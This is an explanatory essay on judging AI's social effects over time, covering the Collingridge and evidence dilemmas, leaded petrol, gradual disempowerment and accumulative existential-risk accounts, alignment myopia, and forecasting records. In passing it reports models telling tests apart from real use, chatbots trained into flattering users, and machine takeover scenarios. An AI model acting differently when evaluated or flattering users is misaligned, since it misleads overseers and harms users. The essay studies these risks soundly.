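# Judging the impact of AI over time and assessing the long-run dangers of AI research before they appear

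## What it means to assess a technology over time

Technology assessment is the study of how a technology affects people, institutions and the environment, done to help someone decide whether to permit, fund, change or restrict it. Even a careful assessment can be badly wrong thirty years later, because engineers alter the technology, people find new uses for it, and researchers learn to measure effects they previously missed. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to assess partly because its capabilities change fast while evidence about its effects on society comes in slowly.

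Leaded petrol is a clear example. Fuel companies first added tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1922, and at first it seemed to endanger factory workers. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* recounts that five workers died at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, and that 80% of those affected had convulsions. On 21 April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned of a slower danger to everyone else. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. A federal hearing the next month settled the additive's future, and production resumed after a brief pause. By the 1970s and 1980s virtually every country put lead in its motor fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)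 did not propose a health-based regulation until 23 February 1972. Researchers now hold that no level of lead is safe.

In 1925 someone assessing leaded petrol could count the deaths at Bayway, but the lost IQ, heart disease and millions of early deaths that researchers have since traced to the fuel were still to come. Even so, one expert, Henderson, foresaw the harm almost exactly, but his forecast did not prevail.

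A *one-time assessment* is a judgement of benefits and harms based on evidence from a single moment. *Repeated assessment* means asking the same questions at several dates so that readers can compare the answers. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence does this with *standing questions*, a fixed list that each new review panel answers again. Organised technology assessment began in the United States in the 1960s, and its early subjects included supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Several European parliaments now have offices for it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal technology assessment has rarely guided collective decisions in advance, and has shifted towards easier questions or become a procedural routine.

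### Four questions inside "long-term risk"

People who study AI's effects on society often sort them into "near-term" issues, such as biased algorithms and data privacy, and "long-term" issues, such as machines that surpass human intelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that this pair of words bundles together four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the issue concern today's systems, or much more advanced ones?
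- Impacts: do the effects on society come soon, or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do researchers understand the issue, and how much of it is speculation?
- Extremity: how large could the effects be?

Each of these questions has answers along a scale, but the usual vocabulary allows only two, near-term and long-term, and a single definition sometimes switches between questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date (those society is "grappling with today") and long-term issues by capability (those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced). Many issues fit neither definition neatly. Injustices from algorithms now in use might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, so they would be near-term in capability and long-term in impact. Leaded petrol was a similar case,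 since the capability arrived in 1922 and the harm peaked half a century later.

Capable people have argued past each other by confusing when an AI capability will arrive with how severe its harm would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, which is a claim about severity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded on timing, citing survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed such systems were imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem now.

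The four questions are distinct, but their answers are related. The most extreme harms tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty drives much of the hostility between the two research camps. Clearer vocabulary will not settle whether extremity or certainty should count for more, but it does reveal issues that both camps skip, above all effects five or ten years out. An essay from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, puts the most useful range at 5 to 15 years, where current trends still give some guidance and the effects are not yet entrenched.

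That recommendation depends on the trends continuing, and the expected dates for AI capabilities have shifted considerably since. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* notes that in mid-2022 many people thought real competence with language, art or common sense would not arrive before artificial general intelligence, a machine as broadly able as a person. Within a few years, general-purpose models were doing much of that work. An issue that a researcher classified as "long-term" in 2020 because of the capability it required may therefore be a current issue, though when it will cause harm is as uncertain as before.

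### The Collingridge dilemma

The range recommended in the Cambridge essay is an attempt to escape a problem that David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and somebody must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, which is the information problem. The power problem is that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Together, the two problems are known as the *Collingridge dilemma*.

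Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but had no way to foresee air pollution, leaded fuel or the strain on oil supplies. Decades later those effects were well known, but changing the car meant changing much else. *Entrenchment* is the growing difficulty of changing a technology as people, firms and laws come to depend on it. Collingridge stressed a technical cause, which is that altering one mature technology requires altering many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political cause. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared, so people with something to lose defend the technology well before those it harms are aware of the harm.

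Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, so he did not see his dilemma as a law of nature that makes control hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more often than it engages with the rest of his argument. There are also good reasons to doubt that the two halves of the dilemma are as absolute as they sound.

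Knowledge of a technology's effects comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but Croy notes that forecasters then were far better placed than those in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new machine's risks are predictable when it burns a familiar fuel and emits a familiar gas. Risks are harder to predict when the mechanism of harm is new. For example, manufacturers had long sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as harmless when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them depletes the ozone layer.

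Technologies also differ in how easily they can be controlled. Collingridge considered civil nuclear power the strongest example of his dilemma, but its safety record turned out far better than people in the 1970s expected. The same article credits the small number of plants, competent operators and multiple backup safety systems, though it concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. AI has few of these advantages. The article lists it among the technologies that are so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target, and it finds risks hardest to foresee when a general capability has many uses and the harm depends on how people use it.

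More recently, *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that Collingridge's information problem describes when knowledge is missing without explaining why. Sometimes the knowledge exists but is scattered among different people. In the paper's example, a data engineer adds a routine step that turns addresses into map locations, which feeds the demographic make-up of neighbourhoods into a system's risk scores. The engineer sees the step as a technical detail, and the people who worry about fairness don't know about it. If that account is right, waiting will not necessarily reveal such facts, and some of what Collingridge considered unknowable in a technology's early years can be learned by asking the right employee.

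### The evidence dilemma

Legislatures and regulators also move more slowly than technologies do. This difficulty is usually called the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses it alongside Collingridge. The best-known statement of what it means for AI comes from a series of reviews that governments launched after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an *evidence dilemma* in which policymakers must weigh AI's benefits and risks without much scientific evidence, and measures they take early may prove ineffective or unnecessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put this more sharply, saying that acting too early may introduce harmful interventions or entrench ineffective ones, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious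 damage.

The two dilemmas sound alike, but waiting causes a different problem in each. In Collingridge's dilemma, people lose the power to change the technology, because by the time they know what to change, changing it is too expensive. In the evidence dilemma, people are harmed while researchers are still gathering data, even if the technology remains easy to change. The dilemmas also differ on acting early. Collingridge's early regulator knows too little to justify acting at all, whereas the regulator Bengio and colleagues describe can act but may make a lasting mistake, so that the policy becomes entrenched along with the technology or instead of it.

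A company that runs a new model only on its own servers can withdraw it overnight. For a while, then, a regulator who waits for evidence may not know the model's effects but loses little ability to control them. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can recall them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The release becomes irreversible on the first day, before anyone depends on the model or knows what it does.

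The severity of the evidence dilemma depends partly on how much proof a government demands. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. They want governments to make seeking evidence their first regulatory aim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addresses the same dilemma and treats growing the evidence base as a complement to other measures, such as incentives for insurance. The EPA faced a version of this problem in 1972 with its proposal on lead in petrol. The proposal relied on interpreting the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm, and scientists who would support it in public were hard to find, according to *A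 Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

### What there is to assess

Evidence on AI concerns several things that become observable at different times. The first is a research result, such as a new training method. An assessor can study what the method makes possible, but it has no users and so no record of effects. A trained model comes next, and evaluators can test it before release. Test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap", and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A product in use produces complaints, incident reports and studies of users. Society's overall use of AI becomes observable last, in employment figures or in how people learn and form opinions.

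The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a separate document on research priorities, likewise distinguishes evaluating systems from assessing downstream impacts and monitoring the AI ecosystem. A finding about one object of assessment does not transfer to the next. A model may pass every safety test and still be part of a product that makes some users lonelier. A product that serves each customer well may also reduce the number of jobs across an economy in which beginners learn a trade.

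The time between a research result and its widespread use has been shrinking. According to *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the doctoral research behind Google's PageRank took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, while by 2010 a result on predicting clicks could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that frontier research still takes a long time to become products that people use. The essay partly agrees, but expects adoption to be slow in some sectors and nearly instant in others. Where adoption is nearly instant, a product has already reached a large number of people by the time its use produces the first evidence of its effects.

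### Terms for comparing one date with another

A *baseline* is a measurement taken before a change, against which assessors compare later ones. A school can get one by testing its pupils' unaided writing before it introduces a chatbot, but it cannot go back for one if it first thinks of testing two years later. It is hard to know what to measure. Croy, discussing the car, remarks that people in 1908 had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor air pollution.

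*Delayed harm* first appears some time after its cause. A small child who breathes in lead may fail at school or get into trouble with the law years later as a result. This differs from harm that is discovered late, such as that from CFCs, which were already harmful before Molina and Rowland identified the danger. *Accumulating harm* consists of many effects that are each too small to cause alarm but add up, as the lead from many tanks of petrol did in cities. AI might cause this kind of harm if people gradually lose skills as they hand over more and more of their thinking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

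*Attribution* means establishing how much of an observed change AI caused. The same review reports no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Suppose, hypothetically, that jobs for young writers fall by 10% over two years while jobs for young people in occupations with little exposure to AI fall by 6%. The gap of four percentage points is a first estimate of AI's effect, but it is valid only if jobs in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. A *longitudinal study*, which measures the same people or organisations several times over months or years, helps by showing who changed and in what order.

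A *warning sign* is a measurable event or trend, chosen in advance, that would show a danger coming closer, and a *threshold* is the value of that sign at which a stated response is due. For example, in the EPA's case against leaded petrol, its scientists found that lead disturbed the production of heme, a component of red blood cells, particularly above 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. They interpreted this as an early stage of the nerve damage already known at higher levels. If a government had chosen a blood lead level in the 1920s, while leaded petrol was still new, and agreed to test people's blood and act when that level was reached, it would have had a warning sign and a threshold.

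## Why a single assessment of AI misleads

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people could have the power to stop a machine and still fail to stop it, because they would find out too late that they should. Human criticism of fast machines, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

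Wiener also argues in the same article that science develops too slowly for a scientist to see more than a small part of the process. He compares 50 years of science to one day in a person's life. He wanted scientists who believe that science serves human ends to re-evaluate that belief continually, though he thought this only partly possible. He therefore had reason to keep checking both because machines may act too fast for people to correct them and because the consequences of research may unfold too slowly for any one person to observe.

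Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned from play, replied in *Science* that September. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are ones its programmer specified or ones that follow from those. Wiener had already rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it, pointing to checkers machines that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But whether machines have a will does not settle the question of timing, since the bottle factory ruins its owner without having any intentions of its own.

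Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not changed his mind by 1981, when he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in comments drafted for an editor, since computers had contributed a great deal to human progress (Samuel, 1981). That was a reasonable verdict on two decades of evidence. The same comments report that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers because he thought they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. He had also expected them to be poor at storing and processing information, which had become their main use by 1981. Samuel noted this change but still endorsed Wiener's reassuring conclusion of 1952, although much of the reasoning behind it was out of date.

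### The argument

The case for repeated assessment has four premises.

1. What an AI system can do, and what people use it for, changes after the assessment.
2. Some of its effects are delayed or accumulate.
3. An effect that is good in the short run may be bad in the long run, and the reverse.
4. People and institutions adapt to AI, which may reduce the harm or increase it.

A judgement of AI that was accurate when made may be wrong later, and assessors cannot tell from that date's evidence alone whether it will be.

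The premises are qualified with words like "some" and "may", so the conclusion must be too. They are also fairly independent of each other. For example, if engineers froze every AI system tomorrow, this year's report would still miss a harm that takes five years to appear. It is therefore useful to ask how well the evidence supports each premise for AI, and how large an error each could cause.

### Changing capabilities and uses

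An AI system's risk can change even when nobody has altered the system. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems into fixed categories such as "low risk" and "high risk". A model that is low-risk by itself may produce high-risk outcomes once an organisation builds it into a longer chain of decisions. Suppose a bank buys a program to summarise meetings, and its staff begin using it to summarise loan applications. An omission by the same program could now lead the bank to refuse someone a mortgage.

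Paz reasons from the general properties of complex systems about what can happen, and does not estimate how often it does. The argument also suggests that assessors can limit the problem by keeping their findings narrow. A finding about one version of a model in one use will last longer than a finding about "AI in banking", because the assessor can state exactly what would make it stop applying. But a narrow finding covers very little of what the public wants to know.

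### Accounts of slow harm

Researchers have theorised most about the premise that AI's effects are delayed and accumulate. Their theories cover effects ranging from the collapse of civilisation to changes in a single user, with better evidence for the smaller-scale effects.

An *existential risk* is a possible outcome in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. Writers on AI have usually imagined this happening suddenly, with a superintelligent machine seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She proposes four causal steps. A disturbance begins in one place, such as a fault in one AI model. It spreads to systems that depend on that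 model. It then grows, because other systems build on the flawed output and feed it back. Finally, the whole network reaches a threshold where one more modest shock tips it into a different state.

Small failures have spread and grown in real systems. Kasirzadeh cites small trading errors that set off chains of automated trades, and failures at one power station that travelled through an electrical grid. But AI has never tipped a whole society into collapse. She illustrates that step with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights make one another worse. In her scenario, automation has by then eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, but this figure is not a forecast. She also leaves open where the threshold for collapse lies, so someone who documents a rise in deepfakes cannot use the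 hypothesis to tell how close society is to it.

Her account does identify a specific way assessments can fail. Separate panels on deepfakes, job losses and surveillance may each correctly report a tolerable harm while nobody examines how the three interact. Repeating the assessments every year would not fix this unless some of them examined the harms together.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no triggering event and no machine with hostile aims. Their chain runs as follows:

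- Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but these systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative.
- Competition pushes firms and governments to replace those people with AI. As they do, the need for people declines, and with it much of the reason to serve them.
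- Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI pursues the reward more effectively than human staff did.
- Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that profit from AI, for instance, can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion.
- Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle to obtain basic necessities.

The beginning of this chain has the most support. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, which shows how much the economy has depended on human work. *Rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture is a clear example of trouble in one system spreading to others.

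The prediction that AI will replace human labour wholesale has some evidence against it, because labour's steady 60% share survived a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may become a better substitute for human thinking in general. Most of their argument depends on this claim. If it is right, history offers little guidance, since no state or economy has ever run without needing people.

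*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need. Most of its remedies come at the end of that sequence, in managing how society absorbs AI and in meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. An economist might find that the payments had solved the problem, while a political scientist ten years later might find that voters had lost much of their leverage. No state has yet tried this, so both findings are conjecture.

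### When the sign changes

Kulveit and colleagues also give an example of effects that reverse. In a simplified model, based on simulations by other economists, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who studied pay during the early years would truthfully report that AI was good for workers. Because the model assumes that automation reaches every task, it shows only that wages can rise before a collapse, not that they will collapse.

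Researchers have begun to collect data on how AI affects individual users. Developers usually tune chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to give more answers of that kind. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that these ratings record little beyond what pleases people in the moment. "Alignment" in the title means making a model's behaviour match what people want, and "myopia" is the assumption that what users prefer now will also be good for them later.

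The causal story has four steps. Users give high ratings to answers that save them effort, flatter them or soothe them. Training then produces more such answers. Over months, repeated use changes how users think, their relationships, their emotions and their sense of themselves. When enough people change, workplaces and social norms change as well.

There is some evidence that repeated use changes users. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise, and research finding that flattering chatbots made people less willing to accept responsibility for a quarrel or repair the relationship. There is less evidence for the effects on society. Several studies find that AI makes people's ideas more alike, but researchers are speculating when they suggest that people will contribute less to shared knowledge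 or that chatbots will alter how communities remember their past, as Denton and colleagues make clear. They also say that the training method is only one of several causes. People might lose skills by handing over their work even to a chatbot that nobody had trained to please them.

Denton and colleagues propose training for long-term well-being, which requires somebody to decide what is good for users who may want something else. They acknowledge this problem of paternalism and note that ideas of well-being differ between cultures. An assessor faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the verdict may depend on which quantity the assessor chooses to measure.

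### A made-up example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writing tool raises an employee's performance by 8 points as soon as she starts using it, and that her own skill then falls by 1 point a month. Her performance in month *t* differs by 8 − *t* points from what it would have been if she had never had the tool. Over the first *n* months, these differences add up to *n*(15 − *n*)/2.

| Month | Net effect in that month | Running total since the start | Change in her unaided skill |
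|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | +7 | −1 |
| 4 | +4 | +22 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | +28 | −8 |
| 12 | −4 | +18 | −12 |
| 15 | −7 | 0 | −15 |
| 16 | −8 | −8 | −16 |

An assessor who visits in month 1 finds a clear benefit, one who visits in month 8 finds no effect, and one who visits in month 12 finds harm. All three measured correctly. Even in month 12, assessors with the same records could disagree, because the employee now performs 4 points worse than she would have without the tool, but her employer has had 18 points more work out of her over the year. This running total stays positive until month 15, when it reaches zero. The employer would use it to judge whether buying the tool has paid off so far. Someone assessing the employee's condition would look at the monthly level or at her unaided skill.

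Suppose she gives up the tool in month 12. Unless practice restores her skill, her performance drops from 4 points below where it would have been if she had never used the tool to 12 points below. She would have been better off never starting, but stopping now makes her performance worse. This is entrenchment in one person, and it develops while the running total still looks good.

The example also shows how a careful experiment can miss the harm. A researcher could test the employee with the tool on Monday and without it on Tuesday. The employee would score 8 points higher with the tool whichever month the test took place, because the loss of skill lowers both scores equally. To detect the loss, the researcher needs scores from before the employee adopted the tool, or from comparable people who never used it.

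### How people adapt

So far the employee has let her skill decline, but real people might notice and start practising. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out such responses and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest, political conflict and changes of attitude to slow, divert or reverse the trends. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

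The complaint is largely fair, though somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, but their resistance leads governments to impose more of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe societies slowly learning to cope with spam and addictive social media, and argue that AI may produce new problems faster than people can learn. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group therefore consider adaptation but doubt it will be enough. Jedlička replies with historical analogies, which he says are mainly heuristic. They make resistance plausible but don't show that it would be strong enough.

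Adaptation can also do harm, sometimes before the technology is ready. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Something similar could happen to human skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon take over. If students abandon translation courses because they expect machines to translate everything, translators will become scarce whether or not the machines are good enough. An assessor who tested only what current systems can do would miss this harm.

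Companies also adapt to regulation. According to Paz, firms learn to design products around legal categories, for example by splitting up or rebranding a system so that it falls below a threshold, and the harm moves somewhere with less monitoring. A new rule may therefore make a previously sound assessment wrong. Adaptation thus makes early assessments unreliable, and it is unclear in which direction they will err.

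### Objections

Every assessment, including a repeat, is limited to the evidence available at the time, so the argument against relying on a single one is about how long a decision should stand. Two regulators could look at the same favourable results for the writing tool and both approve it, one permanently and the other for a year, with a test of employees' unaided skill after six months. In the example, that test would show a loss of 6 points while the net effect was still +2. Repeating assessments also has drawbacks. Assessors must be paid, companies have less certainty, and a review is of little use if nobody can change the product by the time the review is finished. These drawbacks may justify a long interval between assessments, or no repetition at all for a trivial product.

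A more serious worry is that a long enough horizon can justify any fear. If the employee lost a point every month, she would be 92 points behind by month 100, which is impossible if she started with only 60 points of skill to lose. If the decline stopped after six months, she would stay 2 points ahead. Both versions give identical results for the first six months, so early data can't distinguish them, and a pessimist can extend the decline as far as he likes. Someone who multiplies a tiny probability by the loss of all future generations can make almost any present benefit look insignificant.

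The best protection is to ask what a prediction of slow harm implies for the next few assessments. In the example, the pessimist has to expect a further loss in months 7 and 8, while the optimist has to expect none. *Gradual Disempowerment* does reasonably well on this test, since Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to track, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does less well as long as nobody can say what a society near its threshold would look like. However, a real danger that gives no sign until it arrives would also fail the test.

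A one-time assessment can miss later benefits as easily as later harms. In a reversed version of the made-up example, a tool's net effect starts at −8 points while people learn to use it, then rises by 1 point a month. It is −7 in month 1, zero in month 8 and +4 in month 12, and the running total stays negative until month 15. An assessor in month 1 would advise against a tool that would later become useful. Denton and colleagues list possible long-run benefits of AI alongside the harms. Tutoring systems that predate generative AI improved learning, people who rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot may feel more confident in the real one, and AI companions may reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have some friends. Samuel similarly complained, in part, that Wiener had been preoccupied with the dangers of computers and had not lived to see how much good they would do.

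Under this objection, the unmeasured future is not a reason for pessimism, though the argument is often misused that way. Early results, whether good or bad, do not justify permanent approval or a permanent ban. Any case for extra caution about harms needs separate support, such as evidence that a particular harm would be irreversible.

Given the four premises, a verdict on AI holds only for a particular date, use and measure, and assessors who want it to last have to check it again. The premises do not show that AI's long-run effects are bad, or that a later assessment would detect them if they were. Denton and colleagues point out that long-term changes in users are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour, because so much else happens in people's lives. They also describe a change in how platforms ran recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. Platforms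 that had been maximising clicks began to look further ahead, but mostly by measuring whether users kept coming back. Addicted users also keep coming back, so the longer-term measure did little to reveal the harm.

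## Why early predictions of danger go wrong

Some people warned of harms from AI that did not occur when predicted, and many others expected to wait years or decades for capabilities that came much sooner. Both kinds of error make the evidence dilemma harder to resolve.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two other prominent AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

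By 2026, the ten years were nearly up and radiologists were thriving. Semafor's *How AI is changing radiology* (2025) reports that their number in the United States has risen and that the field has become more efficient. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and cites a projection that the national supply will grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000.

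Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what software would be able to do from his advice, which assumed that hospitals would then need fewer doctors. Staff numbers show that the advice was wrong, but not whether software now reads a given scan better than a radiologist. To test that, researchers would have to give both the same images. Radiologists train for many years, so a country that followed the advice and closed its training programmes in 2016 would have discovered the mistake long before it could replace the missing doctors.

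### Forecasts that were too low

The best records of underestimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions and checks them against what happens. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled so far. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

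The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, based on the superforecasters' median, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

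The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that answers new questions every month. In late 2025, it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

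This comparison needs care because the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score came from the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models may score lower on later sets, although FRI says the question will now resolve at 33% or more. The set was also small. According to a reader's comment under the post, it had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for three different problems in total. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. Forecasters also disagreed more than the median suggests, since a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

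Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one test of software repair, predicting 88% against a result of 80.9%. They were less accurate about society. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

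In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts and other people's. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People have therefore tended to underestimate what AI can do, while Hinton overestimated how soon it would put a profession out of work.

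### Revised dates for advanced AI

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence, all within 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of that year. Todd notes that the scenario represented the forecasters' mode, the single most likely course of events, and that their median, the date by which they gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, was later.

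The group has since changed its dates several times. Its December 2025 model predicted an "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The article attributes the delay partly to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had expected an automated coder to arrive in late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved his date to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

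In November 2026 the group published a larger revision, this time to its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

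| Forecast made | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, the group's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Before April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

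The November change was mainly a response to an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2026) points out that the evidence concerns one company and a particular set of tasks, and that it is uncertain how much of the speed-up came from AI.

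The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel has also raised its expectations, though by much less. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked the same people how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. However, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The definitions are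 close enough that most of the two-decade gap must be real disagreement.

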